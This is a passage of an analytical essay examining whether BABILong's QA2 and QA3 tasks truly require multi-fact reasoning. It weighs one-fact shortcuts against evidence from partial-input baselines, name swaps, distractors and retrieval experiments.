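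The carrier may also travel less than other people. Five of the twenty sentences in John's story are about him, but four of those describe him handling the apple, and he makes only one of the sixteen journeys. If a carrier made one journey in sixteen, the accuracy of the last-place rule would fall to about 22%, even if the carrier still held the object.

The last-place rule would do better than the model predicts if QA2 stories tend to end soon after the carrier's last journey. Kuratov and colleagues suggest a similar pattern in QA1, where systems that retrieve sentences by similarity may do badly because the relevant fact is "positioned at the end of the text".

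In this model the last-place rule would also score 37.5% on QA1, since finding a carried object is the same as finding its carrier. But QA1 has a much better one-fact rule. Taking the last sentence about the person in the question gives the right answer every time. That rule can't be applied to QA2, where the question names only the object. The best one-fact rule for QA2 must score at least as high as the last-place rule, but we can't tell from this model how much higher it might score.

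Under the same assumptions, the place-before rule for QA3 looks much weaker than it does in Sandra's story. Take a long story in which all four people have visited the bathroom. The last one to arrive brought the football with probability 1/4. In that case, the place named just before is right 37.5% of the time, by the same calculation as before. If someone else brought the football, the rule is right by luck one time in six. Its overall accuracy is about 22%. Guessing at random among the places other than the bathroom, which cannot be the answer, would get 20%. The two-fact shortcut, which follows the last person to enter the bathroom, would get 37.5%. So the QA3 shortcuts work well in short stories with one character, but a one-fact version may be nearly useless in long stories with several.

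One experiment on QA2 produced a score very close to 37.5%, though this may be a coincidence. Das, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?*, built MemReasoner, a model that stores the story sentences in a memory, searches it in several steps, and generates its answer from the single sentence it ends on. The design depends on one sentence containing the answer, with the other facts needed only to find that sentence.

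When Das and colleagues trained MemReasoner on QA2 with only the correct answers, it scored 38% on stories with no background text. When they also marked the supporting facts in 1% of the training stories, it scored 76%, and with all of them marked it was nearly perfect. We would expect a score of 38% from a model that had learned to name the last place, but it could just as well come from a model that follows the chain but often makes errors. Das and colleagues attribute the low score to frequent errors at the second hop.

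### The missing count

A search found no published count of how many released QA2 and QA3 items can be answered by one-fact rules. The two printed items show that the flaw exists, but they are far too few to estimate how common it is, especially since the rules that solve them were chosen with the answers already known.

The closest thing to an audit is a check in *Millie 2* (Krause, 2026), a paper about running a very large language model on a phone. To test the model on inputs of about a million tokens, Krause made four long texts, each combining the stories for 64 questions. The reported results use 64 questions in total, including 16 from QA2 and 16 from QA3. A program verified the answers and found, for each question, at least one supporting fact whose removal changed the answer or left the question unanswerable.

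That is a deletion test, but one-fact questions can pass it, so passing does not show that a question needs two or three facts. The question about John's apple would pass because John's journey is necessary, even though the last-place rule also answers it. The question about Sandra's football would pass because of her journey to the garden. Krause applied the same test to questions from QA1 and QA5, which are labeled as needing only one fact.

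Krause's version of the benchmark makes it harder to answer by naming the last place in the text, because it interleaves 64 stories and that place usually belongs to the wrong one. But to keep the stories separate, Krause gave the characters and objects unique names, such as "John_C01Q01". If every name in a story contains the same code, as this example suggests, a program could use the code in the question to find the right story and then name the last place in it.

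In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, a paper on training models to handle longer inputs, Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026) select harder QA3 items by keeping stories in which the object enters the place named in the question more than once. In their example, the football arrives in the garden first from the bedroom and later from the bathroom. The question asks where the football was before the garden, and the correct answer is the bathroom, where it came from most recently.

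A program that looked for the first mention of the garden would probably answer "bedroom". Mehta and colleagues chose these items so that a model would have to reason about the order of events "rather than simply retrieve a single mention", which suggests they considered other QA3 items more vulnerable to that approach. But their selection does not defeat every one-fact rule. If consecutive sentences describe the football's journey from the bathroom to the garden, a program that starts from the last mention of the garden will still get the right answer.

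They used 305 of these items for most text lengths. They don't report how many stories they selected from, so 305 can't be converted to a percentage of QA3.

Min and colleagues did this kind of count for another benchmark, HotpotQA. More recently, *PRISM* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, examined 50 of the 282 questions labelled "multi-hop" in LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. It classed 36 of the 50 as "fully anchor-discoverable", meaning roughly that a search starting from the terms in the question can reach all the evidence. It estimated that only about 17 of the 282 questions (95% confidence interval 6 to 47) required a link through something the question did not name.

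Those figures don't apply to BABILong, because many of the HotpotQA shortcuts depend on having only one plausible answer of the right type. In QA2 and QA3 every answer is a place, and a story usually mentions several places, so that shortcut is rarely available. The weaknesses in BABILong come mainly from the order of events and the number of characters, which vary from story to story.

Counting the BABILong questions that can be answered from one fact would be easier than it was for HotpotQA, because no human judgement is needed. Each rule in the catalogue takes only a few lines of code. The larger BABILong release has enough items for a precise estimate, and Kuratov and colleagues say that the benchmark includes information on which facts are relevant to each question. A researcher could finalise the rules using the training stories, run them on the test stories with no background text,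 and report the accuracy separately for stories with one character and stories with several. The results would also apply to the longer versions.

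## What happens when part of the input is hidden or the answers are changed

Without a count of the one-fact items in QA2 and QA3, the best evidence comes from experiments on models. Some researchers hid part of each item, while others changed the correct answers, and both measured how far accuracy fell. Models do well on bAbI without everything the tasks were meant to require, but most of these experiments give little evidence about how many facts a model used.

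### Hiding the question

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested all twenty bAbI tasks with partial-input baselines, which are models trained or tested with part of each item hidden or scrambled. If such a model still does well, most of the answers did not depend on that part.

The researchers used a key-value memory network, which stores a text as entries, each with a key for searching and a value to read out. The network searched its memory three times before answering, so it had enough steps to connect several sentences. To hide the question without altering the network, they paired each story with a random question but kept the story's original answer. For example, the story of John's apple might come with "Where is the milk?" and the answer "garden". To hide the story, they randomised it and kept the question.

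| Task | Labelled facts | True data | Question only | Story only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA1 | 1 | 100% | 18% | 53% |
| QA2 | 2 | 100% | 17% | 86% |
| QA3 | 3 | 39% | 22% | 60% |
| QA4 | 1 | 100% | 22% | 59% |
| QA5 | 1 | 99% | 34% | 31% |

Given only the question, the network did about as well on QA1, QA2 and QA3 as a program that always names the most common place. Given only the story, it scored 86% on QA2 and above 50% on 14 of the twenty tasks. It scored 94% on QA13 and 100% on QA20, as well as it did with the true data.

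Clues in the stories may help explain the QA2 score. In the story of John's apple, the apple is the only object anyone handles, so someone who never saw the question could guess that it was about the apple, then find the answer in the normal way. The original bAbI files also place questions between the lines of a running story, so the story for each question ends where that question appears. If the simulator tends to generate questions about recent events, the ending is a clue to the question.

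So the 86% shows that the network can often answer without the question. It doesn't show how many facts the network used, because the network had access to every sentence of the story. A task can depend heavily on its question and still need only one fact. Removing the question lowers accuracy by 47 points on QA1, which needs only one fact, but by only 14 points on QA2. On QA5, another single-fact task, accuracy falls from 99% to 31%.

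The result doesn't rule out a one-fact shortcut. The last-place rule ignores the question, so a network that sees only the story could in principle learn it. The story-only network's score of 86% on QA2 is compatible with the rule being useless or very good, whereas a score of 20% would have been some evidence that the rule is barely better than a guess.

QA1's 53% is above the 37.5% that the idealised model predicts for the last-place rule. Part of the difference may arise because some QA1 stories have only two sentences. These stories have at most two people to ask about, which helps any rule that ignores the question.

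The QA3 scores are harder to interpret, because hiding the question raised accuracy from 39% to 60%. A network given the true question could ignore it and do what the story-only network did, so it should be able to score at least 60%. bAbI has 1,000 test questions per task, so sampling error is only a point or two and can't explain a 21-point gap.

The most likely explanation is that the network trained badly on the original version of QA3. One of the memory models in *Structured Attention Networks* answered 52.6% of QA3 questions correctly, which suggests that 39% is low for this kind of model. Random questions may have helped by making the training items harder to memorise, though Kaushik and Lipton did not test this. The 60% score is still evidence that many QA3 questions can be answered from the story alone, but one pair of scores from a setup that behaved so oddly is a poor basis for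 saying exactly how many.

Kaushik and Lipton did limit how much of a text a model could use, but on another dataset, the Children's Book Test. It gives a model twenty sentences from a book and asks for a word missing from the twenty-first. On missing names, a memory network scored 22.8% when it saw only the last of the twenty sentences and 22.6% when it saw them all. On missing common nouns, seeing only the last sentence lowered its score from 31.6% to 24.8%. The same experiment on QA2 would have tested a one-fact rule directly. Kaushik and Lipton recommend that researchers who publish reading benchmarks report results without the question and without the passage, and check how much of the passage a model needs.

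### Shortcuts in questions about real text

Researchers soon ran more direct tests on questions about Wikipedia articles by preventing models from connecting one fact with another. Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that scores each sentence separately and picks the one most likely to contain the answer. It picked a correct sentence for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions and 66.1% of questions in WikiHop, another multi-hop dataset, compared with about 6% for random choice. These figures somewhat overstate how many questions the model could answer, since finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer.

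Min and colleagues applied the same idea to paragraphs, using a model that read each paragraph alone. It scored 67.1 F1 on HotpotQA, while the best system in their comparison scored 69.8.

Many of these shortcuts work by matching words. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) describes a question about the title that a football organisation gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. A model is meant to identify the father first, but it can find the title by looking for the organisation and the year. Jiang and Bansal found such shortcuts in 26 of 50 sampled questions. When they added documents in which the same words led to a false answer, such as a similar title for somebody else, the share of questions a standard model answered exactly right fell from 42.3% to 26.7%.

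Training on the altered documents brought that model back up to 37.7%, but this doesn't show that it had learned to connect the facts. Min and colleagues found that a model can recover after retraining even if it reads one paragraph at a time and so can't connect paragraphs. When they replaced the irrelevant paragraphs in HotpotQA with more misleading ones, their model fell from 67.1 to 46.8 F1, then recovered to 60.1 after retraining. It must have found other cues within single paragraphs.

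Chen and Durrett recommend their sentence-by-sentence test for new multi-hop datasets, but it would miss the main shortcuts in QA2. A model that processes each sentence separately has no information about which comes last, so it can't apply the last-place rule.

Large language models are less easily misled by matching words. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024) tested three of them on documents made by Jiang and Bansal's method, and none did worse. But all the models it tested lost accuracy when the text contained a complete false chain. For example, one question is about who remade a 1983 driving game, and the added paragraphs describe a different driving game from that year and name the person who remade it. With such additions, GPT-3.5 fell from 77.2 to 52.7 F1, and GPT-4 lost 14 points in the hardest version.

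Bhuiya and colleagues also tested Llama-2-13B on HotpotQA items without the paragraph that links the question to the answer. It still scored 44.2 F1, compared with 68.7 on a set of complete items. So a model that ignores crude word matches may still be able to skip a reasoning step.

Some of this success comes from memory, because a model may already know who remade a famous game. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) replaced the people and places in MuSiQue's reasoning chains with fictional ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact-match score fell 8.2 points, from 59.1% to 50.9%, and adding false chains lowered it another 3.2 points, to 47.7%.

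In the most recent deletion test, *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) took questions that three current models answered correctly and removed the labelled evidence for one step at a time. On average, this prevented a correct answer only 27.4% of the time on MuSiQue and 16.6% on HotpotQA. Removing a similar amount of irrelevant text barely changed accuracy.

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with invented names and complete false paths. Removing a step now prevented a correct answer 94.4% of the time. The rebuilt questions were harder, but with the full text the models answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of them correctly, so these models can use the whole chain when there are few other ways to reach the answer.

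A model may be able to chain facts but still skip steps when a question allows it, which may reconcile two other recent findings. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes that language models often skip the intermediate steps. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) found that models that reason at length before answering did as well with long, noisy texts as with only the relevant passages.

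The low percentages for MuSiQue and HotpotQA don't apply to bAbI. A model can't use general knowledge to work out where John left the apple, although it could have memorised the published story. bAbI stories also lack the long passages in which the same information might appear twice. A complete false path is still useful in bAbI. In QA2, that would be a second person who picks up a different object and takes it somewhere else.

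### When a partial-input baseline fails

A high score on partial input exposes a weakness in a dataset, but a low score doesn't show that the dataset is sound. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrated this with SNLI, a dataset in which a model has to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

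They added a code word to each sentence and arranged the code words so that only the combination revealed the label. For example, when the first sentence contained A, the label was "follows" if the second contained B, "contradicts" if it contained F, and "neither" if it contained D. Each code word appeared equally often with all three labels, so a model given only one sentence could learn nothing from the code. With both sentences, a model could score 100% from the code words alone, without understanding either sentence.

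The original dataset has a weaker version of the same problem. A model that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. When Feng and colleagues also gave it the last noun of the first sentence, accuracy rose to 74.6%, a net correction of 15% of the first model's errors. One of the corrected items pairs "The young boy is crying" with the word "camera". In the training data, children near cameras tend to be smiling, so the model can predict a contradiction where people would see none.

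A program can answer every QA1 question by using the last sentence about the person named. This rule needs the name from the question and the sentence from the story, so it fails when either is hidden. The scores of Kaushik and Lipton's network on QA1, 18% with only the question and 53% with only the story, therefore don't show that the task demands much reasoning.

The place-before rule for QA3 also uses both a word from the question and the order of the story, so it could still have worked even if both partial scores on QA3 had been close to chance. To learn how many facts a task needs, researchers have to limit the facts a model can use while keeping the question.

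### Swapping the place names

Researchers can also edit an item instead of hiding part of it. Ho and colleagues distinguish edits that keep the correct answer, such as the documents Jiang and Bansal added, from edits that change it. Das and colleagues, who built MemReasoner, made the second kind of edit to bAbI. They replaced all six places in the test stories: the office became a library, the garden a garage, the kitchen a cafe, the bathroom an attic, the bedroom a basement and the hallway a gym. The people, objects and order of events stayed the same, as did the supporting facts apart from the new place names.

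Das and colleagues compared MemReasoner with two other language models. The Recurrent Memory Transformer (RMT) processes a text in segments and passes a small amount of stored information from each segment to the next. Mamba processes a text from beginning to end, compressing it into a fixed-size state as it goes. They trained each model separately on QA1 and QA2, using stories with the original place names.

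| Model | QA1, original places | QA1, new places | QA2, original places | QA2, new places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMT | 97.7% | 44.7% | 97.5% | 0.6% |
| Mamba | 100% | 74.4% | 95% | 34.5% |
| MemReasoner, trained on answers only | 100% | 98.6% | 39.5% | 20.7% |
| MemReasoner, all supporting facts marked | – | – | 99.6% | 63.9% |

A general method for tracking a football works as well in a library as in an office. RMT and Mamba were near perfect on the original stories but had not learned such a method, or at least not in a form they could apply to new places. The original results alone would have given a researcher no reason to doubt either model.

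However, the swap is a poor test for one-fact shortcuts, because the last-place rule doesn't depend on particular names either. If Mary's final trip is to the garage instead of the garden, the rule answers "garage", and a model that follows the rule in a general form would score the same as before. So the drop in accuracy is not evidence that RMT or Mamba had been answering from one sentence.

Das and colleagues trained versions of RMT and Mamba to write out the supporting facts as well as the answer, with mixed results. On the new place names, Mamba improved from 34.5% to 45.2% on QA2 but fell from 74.4% to 52.7% on QA1. RMT did worse on both, scoring 31.3% on QA1 and zero on QA2. Writing out the facts may have given the models more practice with the six old place names, which would not help with new ones.

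### Unseen words or a missing hop

These results may have a less interesting explanation. During training, every correct answer was one of six words, so perhaps the models still found the right place but could not output a word that had never been an answer. The swap would then be a test of vocabulary rather than reasoning.

We can check this explanation by comparing QA1 with QA2, since both use the same six new names. If a model finds the right place as often as before and outputs its new name with probability w, then w for RMT on QA1 would be 44.7/97.7, or about 0.46. With the same w on QA2, RMT should score about 45% (0.46 × 97.5%), but it scored 0.6%. By the same calculation, Mamba should score 71% on QA2, but it scored 34.5%.

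RMT produced unseen place names for nearly half of the QA1 questions, and Mamba for about three quarters, so a fixed difficulty with new words can't explain both the QA1 and QA2 scores. The swap did more damage on QA2, and the additional hop is an obvious possible cause.

But w could differ between the tasks, because Das and colleagues trained a separate model for each. The QA2 model may depend more on the old words. They trained RMT for ten epochs (passes through the data) at each stage, adding one segment per stage. QA1 needed two segments and QA2 up to four, so the QA2 model could have trained for about twice as many epochs.

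Longer training seems to matter. In a separate experiment on QA2, MemReasoner scored 78.0% on the new places after 66 epochs and 47.3% after 100. Its accuracy on the original places was 99% or better both times. The number of hops was the same throughout, so the extra training must have made the model worse with new place names.

RMT's score of 0.6% is also too low to result from a failure of reasoning alone. A model that lost track of the football but could still name places from the story would guess correctly about one time in six, or 17%. RMT must hardly ever have named one of the new places, unless it systematically chose wrong ones. It probably kept answering with words such as "kitchen" and "garden", which no longer appeared in the story.

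Another RMT result supports this. Das and colleagues tested a smaller RMT fine-tuned on BABILong itself. With new place names and no background text, it scored 1.6% on QA2 and only 12.4% on QA1. QA1 has no second hop, so a model can score below chance purely because it doesn't produce the new names.

The vocabulary explanation is probably right for RMT on QA2, so we can't tell much from its score about whether it was chaining facts. But Mamba's 34.5% is well above what guessing would give, so the model must have been producing new place names for many QA2 questions. Some of its errors could come from the additional hop.

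Das and colleagues report only accuracy, but a list of the wrong answers would help separate the two problems. If a model answers "kitchen" when the story has no kitchen, it has a problem with vocabulary. If it answers "cafe" when the football is in the attic, it has probably followed the wrong person or event. A researcher could also restrict the model's answers to places in the story, which would remove the vocabulary problem.

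### Adding more journeys

Das and colleagues also made a harder version of BABILong, called BABILong-soft. Instead of background text, they added distractor facts, such as "Daniel journeyed to the garden", up to 4,000 tokens. To preserve the correct answer, they added no sentence mentioning the same person after the supporting fact that gives the final place.

This should make the last-place rule fail. When an added sentence comes last, the person who determines the answer never makes the final journey, so the last place is right only by chance, about 17% of the time. A reader who tracks the object would still be right every time, but would have many more sentences to check.

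On QA1, every model did worse on BABILong-soft than on BABILong, with the smallest drop for MemReasoner. On QA2, all of them lost accuracy more sharply as the text grew longer, including an RMT that had trained on BABILong samples. We would expect this pattern from models that relied on the ends of stories, but also from models that chain facts and get lost among hundreds of similar sentences. The drop therefore doesn't show which kind of model these were.

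The method of preserving the answer also creates a new shortcut. After the key journey, the added sentences mention only the other three people, so in a long item those three keep moving until near the end, while the person who matters stops travelling early. A program could often answer QA2 correctly, without reading anything about the object, by finding the person whose last journey comes earliest and naming the place they went to. The models trained on the original stories had no chance to learn this rule, but a model trained on BABILong-soft might. Barring a randomly chosen bystander from the same number of journeys would make the rule less reliable.

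### A shortcut in variable tracking

Das and colleagues attribute one result on another task, variable tracking, to a shortcut. The task comes from RULER, another benchmark of long inputs. One line might set the variable DDDDD to 13075, and another might set YYYYY equal to DDDDD. The question asks for every variable with the value 13075, so a solver has to follow the link from DDDDD to YYYYY. Each number and the variables linked to it form a chain, and each item contained two to ten chains.

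RMT did very well on the training items but scored 74.6% on new ones, even without padding. It was right 61.5% of the time with eight chains and only 3% with ten, although its training had included both. These figures don't quite match, because even with perfect scores on items with two, four and six chains, the simple average over the five sizes would be 72.9%, not 74.6%.

Das and colleagues don't say what the shortcut was, and the failure may have another cause. They set RMT's segment size to the median length of the training items. If each item size was equally common, items with eight or ten chains would have been too long for one segment. RMT may have lost information between segments rather than relied on a rule that failed with many chains. Either way, RMT failed almost completely on the largest items, which its 74.6% average doesn't show.

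MemReasoner at first scored only 28.1% on the same test. When Das and colleagues marked the supporting facts in 1% of the training items, it scored above 90%, including on items padded to 16,000 tokens. So the model could learn the task with a little guidance about the intermediate steps.

### From QA2 to QA1

The strongest evidence of chaining in these experiments comes from changing the question. Das and colleagues took models trained only on QA2 and tested them on QA1. The models had learned to answer "Where is the football?" and now had to answer "Where is Daniel?" With no background text, RMT scored 100% and Mamba 86%.

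A model that had learned the last-place rule on QA2 could not do this. The rule doesn't use the question, and Kaushik and Lipton's network scored only 53% on QA1 when it had no useful question. To reach 100%, RMT must have used the name in the question to find that person's latest journey, which is the second hop of QA2.

The test doesn't isolate the first hop, from the football to its carrier, but RMT also answered 97.5% of the original QA2 questions correctly. The simplest explanation for both scores is that it identified the carrier and then looked up the carrier's location, at least when the places had familiar names. A rule based only on the end of the story might explain part of the QA2 score, but not why the model could track any named person.

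The skill was fragile. When added book text brought the items to 1,000 tokens, RMT fell to 19% on QA1 and Mamba to 33%. Neither was trained with background text, and models fine-tuned on BABILong can handle much longer inputs. MemReasoner transferred less well to the short stories, scoring 45% after training on answers alone and 56% with all the supporting facts marked. One likely reason is that Das and colleagues kept it at two memory searches, as in its QA2 training, although QA1 needs only one.

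Older GPT-3 results, which Das and colleagues quote for comparison, also suggest that QA2 involves an extra step. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 98.4% on QA1 and 60.8% on QA2. When it was prompted to write out its reasoning, its score rose to 72.2% on QA2, which is supposed to have intermediate steps, but slipped to 97.3% on QA1.

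## Evidence that BABILong does test chaining

Like GPT-3, other language models tend to score lower on QA2 than on QA1. Kuratov and colleagues tested a range of models at 0K, with no book text to search, and median accuracy fell from 99% on QA1 to 64% on QA2 and 38% on QA3.

This is a good argument for the benchmark. A network trained on thousands of bAbI stories can learn where the answer tends to appear, but a general-purpose model gets only a task description and two worked examples, so it has little chance to learn the simulator's quirks. If such models could answer most QA2 questions from one easily found sentence, they should have scored about as well on QA2 as on QA1.

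### Accuracy and the number of facts

Across more of the tasks, the pattern is less tidy.

| Task | Relevant facts | Facts per story | Median accuracy at 0K |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA1 | 1 | 2–10 | 99% |
| QA2 | 2 | 2–68 | 64% |
| QA3 | 3 | 4–320 | 38% |
| QA4 | 1 | 2 | 55% |
| QA5 | 1 | 2–126 | 80% |
| QA7 | 1–10 | 2–52 | 28% |
| QA8 | 1–8 | 2–50 | 77% |

QA4 has one relevant fact and only two sentences, yet its median of 55% is lower than QA2's. In the printed QA4 item, the garden is south of the bathroom, the bedroom is north of the bathroom, and the question is what is south of the bathroom. That leaves two possible answers, so a model that ignored the compass directions would be right half the time. Both worked examples in the prompt have the same form. If the rest of the task does too, the median is barely better than chance.

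QA7 and QA8 have similar numbers of relevant facts, but their median scores differ by 49 points, so a low score doesn't show that a question needs many facts.

Defenders can reply that comparing only QA1, QA2 and QA3 is fairer, because all three use sentences about people moving around, whereas QA4 tests compass directions. But those three differ in more than the number of facts, since QA2 asks about an object instead of a person, QA3 asks about the past, and the stories get much longer.

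*Voltic* (2026), a paper on models with recurrent memory, reports that QA3 items at 0K can reach 1,252 tokens, while items in the 1K set have between 896 and 1,057. Some 0K stories, which have no background text, are therefore longer than anything in the 1K set, so the two sets can't contain all the same questions. This probably explains why Mehta and colleagues had 305 of their harder QA3 items at most context lengths but only 264 at 1K.

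QA5 is a rough control for story length. Its longest stories have 126 sentences, nearly twice as many as QA2's, but only one fact is relevant. If length alone explained the fall from QA1 to QA2, QA5 should be harder than QA2, but its median score is 16 points higher. Maximum length is a poor guide to average length, and QA5 asks a different kind of question, but the comparison favours the view that BABILong tests chaining.

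The fall in accuracy is also too large to come from repeating the QA1 step. If a model finds a person's location 99% of the time, it should find two locations correctly about 98% of the time and three about 97% of the time. Something else in QA2 and QA3 must be much harder, such as working out who has the object or putting events in order.

Ordinary text provides better evidence that dependent steps make questions harder. In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) assembled 6,550 questions about long documents and measured the "reasoning depth" of each, which is the number of steps in the longest sequence where each step depends on the one before. Looking up two films' release dates and comparing them has a depth of two, because the comparison depends on the lookups but neither lookup depends on the other. Reasoning depth is close to a count of hops, except that it also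 counts the final comparison.

Across four recent models, scores were lower on deeper questions after the researchers controlled for text length, how much evidence a question needed and how scattered that evidence was. Within the same task, the predicted score was 1.6 percentage points lower for a question at the 75th percentile of depth than for one at the 25th, far less than the 35-point gap between QA1 and QA2. The measure of depth is noisy, since two AI annotators agreed on it for only 65.6% of questions, and this may hide part of the effect. Still, depth alone seems unlikely to explain the fall on bAbI.

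### What the medians rule out

A model that does badly on QA2 evidently isn't using a shortcut that works well. But we can't infer from a low score how the model got its correct answers, so we need to compare the medians with what a shortcut could score.

In the idealised model of bAbI, naming the last place in the story correctly answers 37.5% of QA2 questions. If that estimate is roughly correct, then for a model with the median QA2 score of 64%, the questions that it answered correctly and this rule gets wrong must make up at least 26% of the total. For QA3, the idealised model also gives 37.5% for the two-fact shortcut, which follows the last person to enter the place in the question. The median QA3 score is 38%. The match is probably a coincidence, but a typical 2024 model could have reached its QA3 score without connecting three facts.

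The prompts also made it easier for these models to find shortcuts. In both worked examples for QA2, where Charlie takes a bottle to the balcony and Alan takes a screwdriver to the kitchen, the correct answer is the last place mentioned. A model could infer that the last place is always right. The prompt does explain how objects move, and most models probably followed that explanation, but an example in which somebody else travels last, like the one in the QA1 prompt, would have removed the ambiguity.

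The QA3 prompt has a different flaw. The question in its second example is where the football was before the bedroom, but the sample answer begins "Before the kitchen". This may have lowered some models' QA3 scores by a few points.

Nor were these models necessarily new to the task, since their training data may have included the published bAbI stories.

### Scores since 2024

The medians come from models that are now old. Of these, only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 85% on QA2 at 0K, and none reached 80% on QA3.

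A search found no 2026 scores at 0K for leading models on individual tasks. The newest figures come from *STILL* (2026), a paper on making language models cheaper to run. It compares three modified versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, each with a memory limit of 256 tokens. At 0K they scored 93% to 100% on QA1, 65% to 82% on QA4 and 62% to 83% on QA5. All three tasks require only one fact, so the scores can't show whether the gap between QA1 and QA2 has closed.

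Mehta and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that even frontier models had not saturated QA3, but Stanford AIMS Lab's database page marks BABILong as a whole as saturated. Both could be right if models do nearly perfectly on most tasks but not on QA3, or if the two sources use "saturated" differently. Mehta and colleagues don't say how well frontier models do at 0K, so any remaining errors could come from searching long texts.

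### Why retrieval in one pass fails

Defenders' second argument is based on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system converts the question and each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then gives the language model only the pieces closest to the question, and the model answers from them.

When Kuratov and colleagues tested retrieval by similarity on BABILong, its accuracy was about 60% on QA1 but below random guessing on QA2 and QA3. They explain the failure with the question "Where is the milk?". Matching by similarity finds "Mary got the milk there", but it doesn't favor "Mary travelled to the hallway", which is also needed for the answer, over a sentence about Daniel's journey.

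*Emulating Retrieval Augmented Generation via Prompt Engineering for Enhanced Long Context Comprehension* reports a similar failure. Two models were each tested on 25 QA2 questions at each of three text lengths. With single-pass retrieval, they gave six correct answers out of 150 (4%), while guessing would have given about 25. With the full text, they scored between 24% and 44%. On QA10, a single-fact task whose answers are yes, no or maybe, single-pass retrieval scored between 56% and 72%.

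So retrieval does much better when one fact is enough, which supports the labels more directly than the 0K medians do. Retrieval's below-chance score adds little evidence, because a model that receives only "Mary got the milk there" may reasonably decline to name a place and score zero, while guessing would score 17%.

Kuratov and colleagues also report that their system did not keep the retrieved sentences in order, which caused errors unrelated to hops. A model can't tell where Mary is now from a shuffled list of her journeys. The same problem probably explains much of the error on QA1.

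The failure also rules out only one kind of shortcut. It shows that matching a sentence to the question is a poor way to answer QA2, but the last-place rule uses the order of the journeys rather than matching, and a standard retrieval system doesn't use that order.

### Retrieval in several steps

If QA2 and QA3 require hops, a system that searches again after each discovery should do much better than one that searches only once. *Q-RAG* (Sorokin, Buzun and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a system. It divides the text into pieces of up to 64 tokens and picks the one it rates most useful for the question. It then adds that piece to the question and scores the remaining pieces against this longer query. Once it has found "Mary got the milk there", the query contains Mary's name, so a piece about her journey can score higher than one about Daniel's. On BABILong, the system retrieves up to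 four pieces, and a small language model, Qwen3-4B, answers from them.

The retriever learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), with a reward of 1 if it had found every labelled supporting fact by the end and 0 otherwise. On QA3, its F1 score for finding supporting facts was 97.8 out of 100 at 1K tokens and 96.5 at a million.

This shows that a system can find the labelled facts by searching in steps, but not that all of them are necessary, because the system was rewarded for finding them whether or not they were needed to answer the question.

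The main comparisons on QA3 don't isolate the benefit of the later steps either. The same multi-step procedure scored 15.5 at 1K without the extra training and 20.3 with conventional training on the labelled facts. All three versions searched in several steps, so their scores differ because of the training. Sorokin and colleagues also changed how the system handles order. It sorts the retrieved pieces by their position in the text and takes into account whether a new piece comes before, between or after those it already has. This could explain part of its advantage over ordinary RAG.

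Only the HotpotQA experiments varied the number of steps directly. The closest test on BABILong used QA2, where the retriever stopped once the estimated value of another search fell below a threshold, so raising the threshold made it stop sooner.

| Average pieces retrieved | Questions with all supporting facts found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 6.00 | 99.6% | 88.4% |
| 2.29 | 99.6% | 97.6% |
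| 1.92 | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| 0.22 | 7.0% | 23.0% |

When the average fell from 2.29 pieces to 1.92, accuracy fell by almost 15 points. In the second row, the model was right on about 98% of the questions for which it had all the facts. If that rate also held in the third row, such questions would account for 80.4 of the 83.0 points. The other 2.6 points would come from the 18% of questions with a missing fact, so the model would have answered only about 15% of those correctly, roughly what it would get by guessing.

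This is fairly good evidence that the later steps matter on QA2, but it may apply to only one of the two facts. The retriever probably finds the sentence about the milk first, because that sentence shares a word with the question. If the retriever then stops, it misses the sentence that names the hallway, and nobody could answer without that. To find out whether the sentence about the milk is necessary, researchers would have to give the model only "Mary travelled to the hallway". The model would probably answer "hallway", since it would have no other place to choose from.

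In the first row, the model had all the supporting facts just as often with six pieces as with 2.29, but its accuracy was 9 points lower. The extra pieces presumably misled it by describing other people's journeys or out-of-date ones. With few distractors, even a small model from 2025 could combine the two facts nearly every time.

### When one fact is harder to see

We can also check whether a model uses two facts by making one of them harder to find. Language models often miss evidence in some parts of a long input. Suppose a model finds a fact 90% of the time near the beginning and 50% of the time in the middle, and we put one of two facts in each place. If it needs both, it can't be right more than 50% of the time, apart from lucky guesses. If either fact is enough, it should be right at least 90% of the time. If only one of them matters, the model's accuracy should depend on where we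 put that one.

*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* describes an experiment of this kind on five models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers used 1,246 questions from MuSiQue and 402 from NeoQA, a dataset about invented news events. They gave the models 18 documents, two of which contained the evidence, and divided the document positions into beginning, middle and end.

When both documents were in the same third of the input, the distance between them usually changed accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points. When they were in different thirds, accuracy fell to about the level of the worse of the two thirds. The researchers call this the "Weakest Link Law".

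Telling the models which two documents to use raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 4.8 to 11.5 points when the evidence was at the end, which suggests that the models had often failed to locate a document they could have used.

We would expect this pattern if the models needed both documents, but it is strong evidence of that only if the document containing the answer appeared equally often in the better and worse positions. If it was always in the worse one, a model that read only that document would show the same drop. Another reason for caution about MuSiQue is that when Tao and colleagues removed the evidence for one step, current models could usually still answer.

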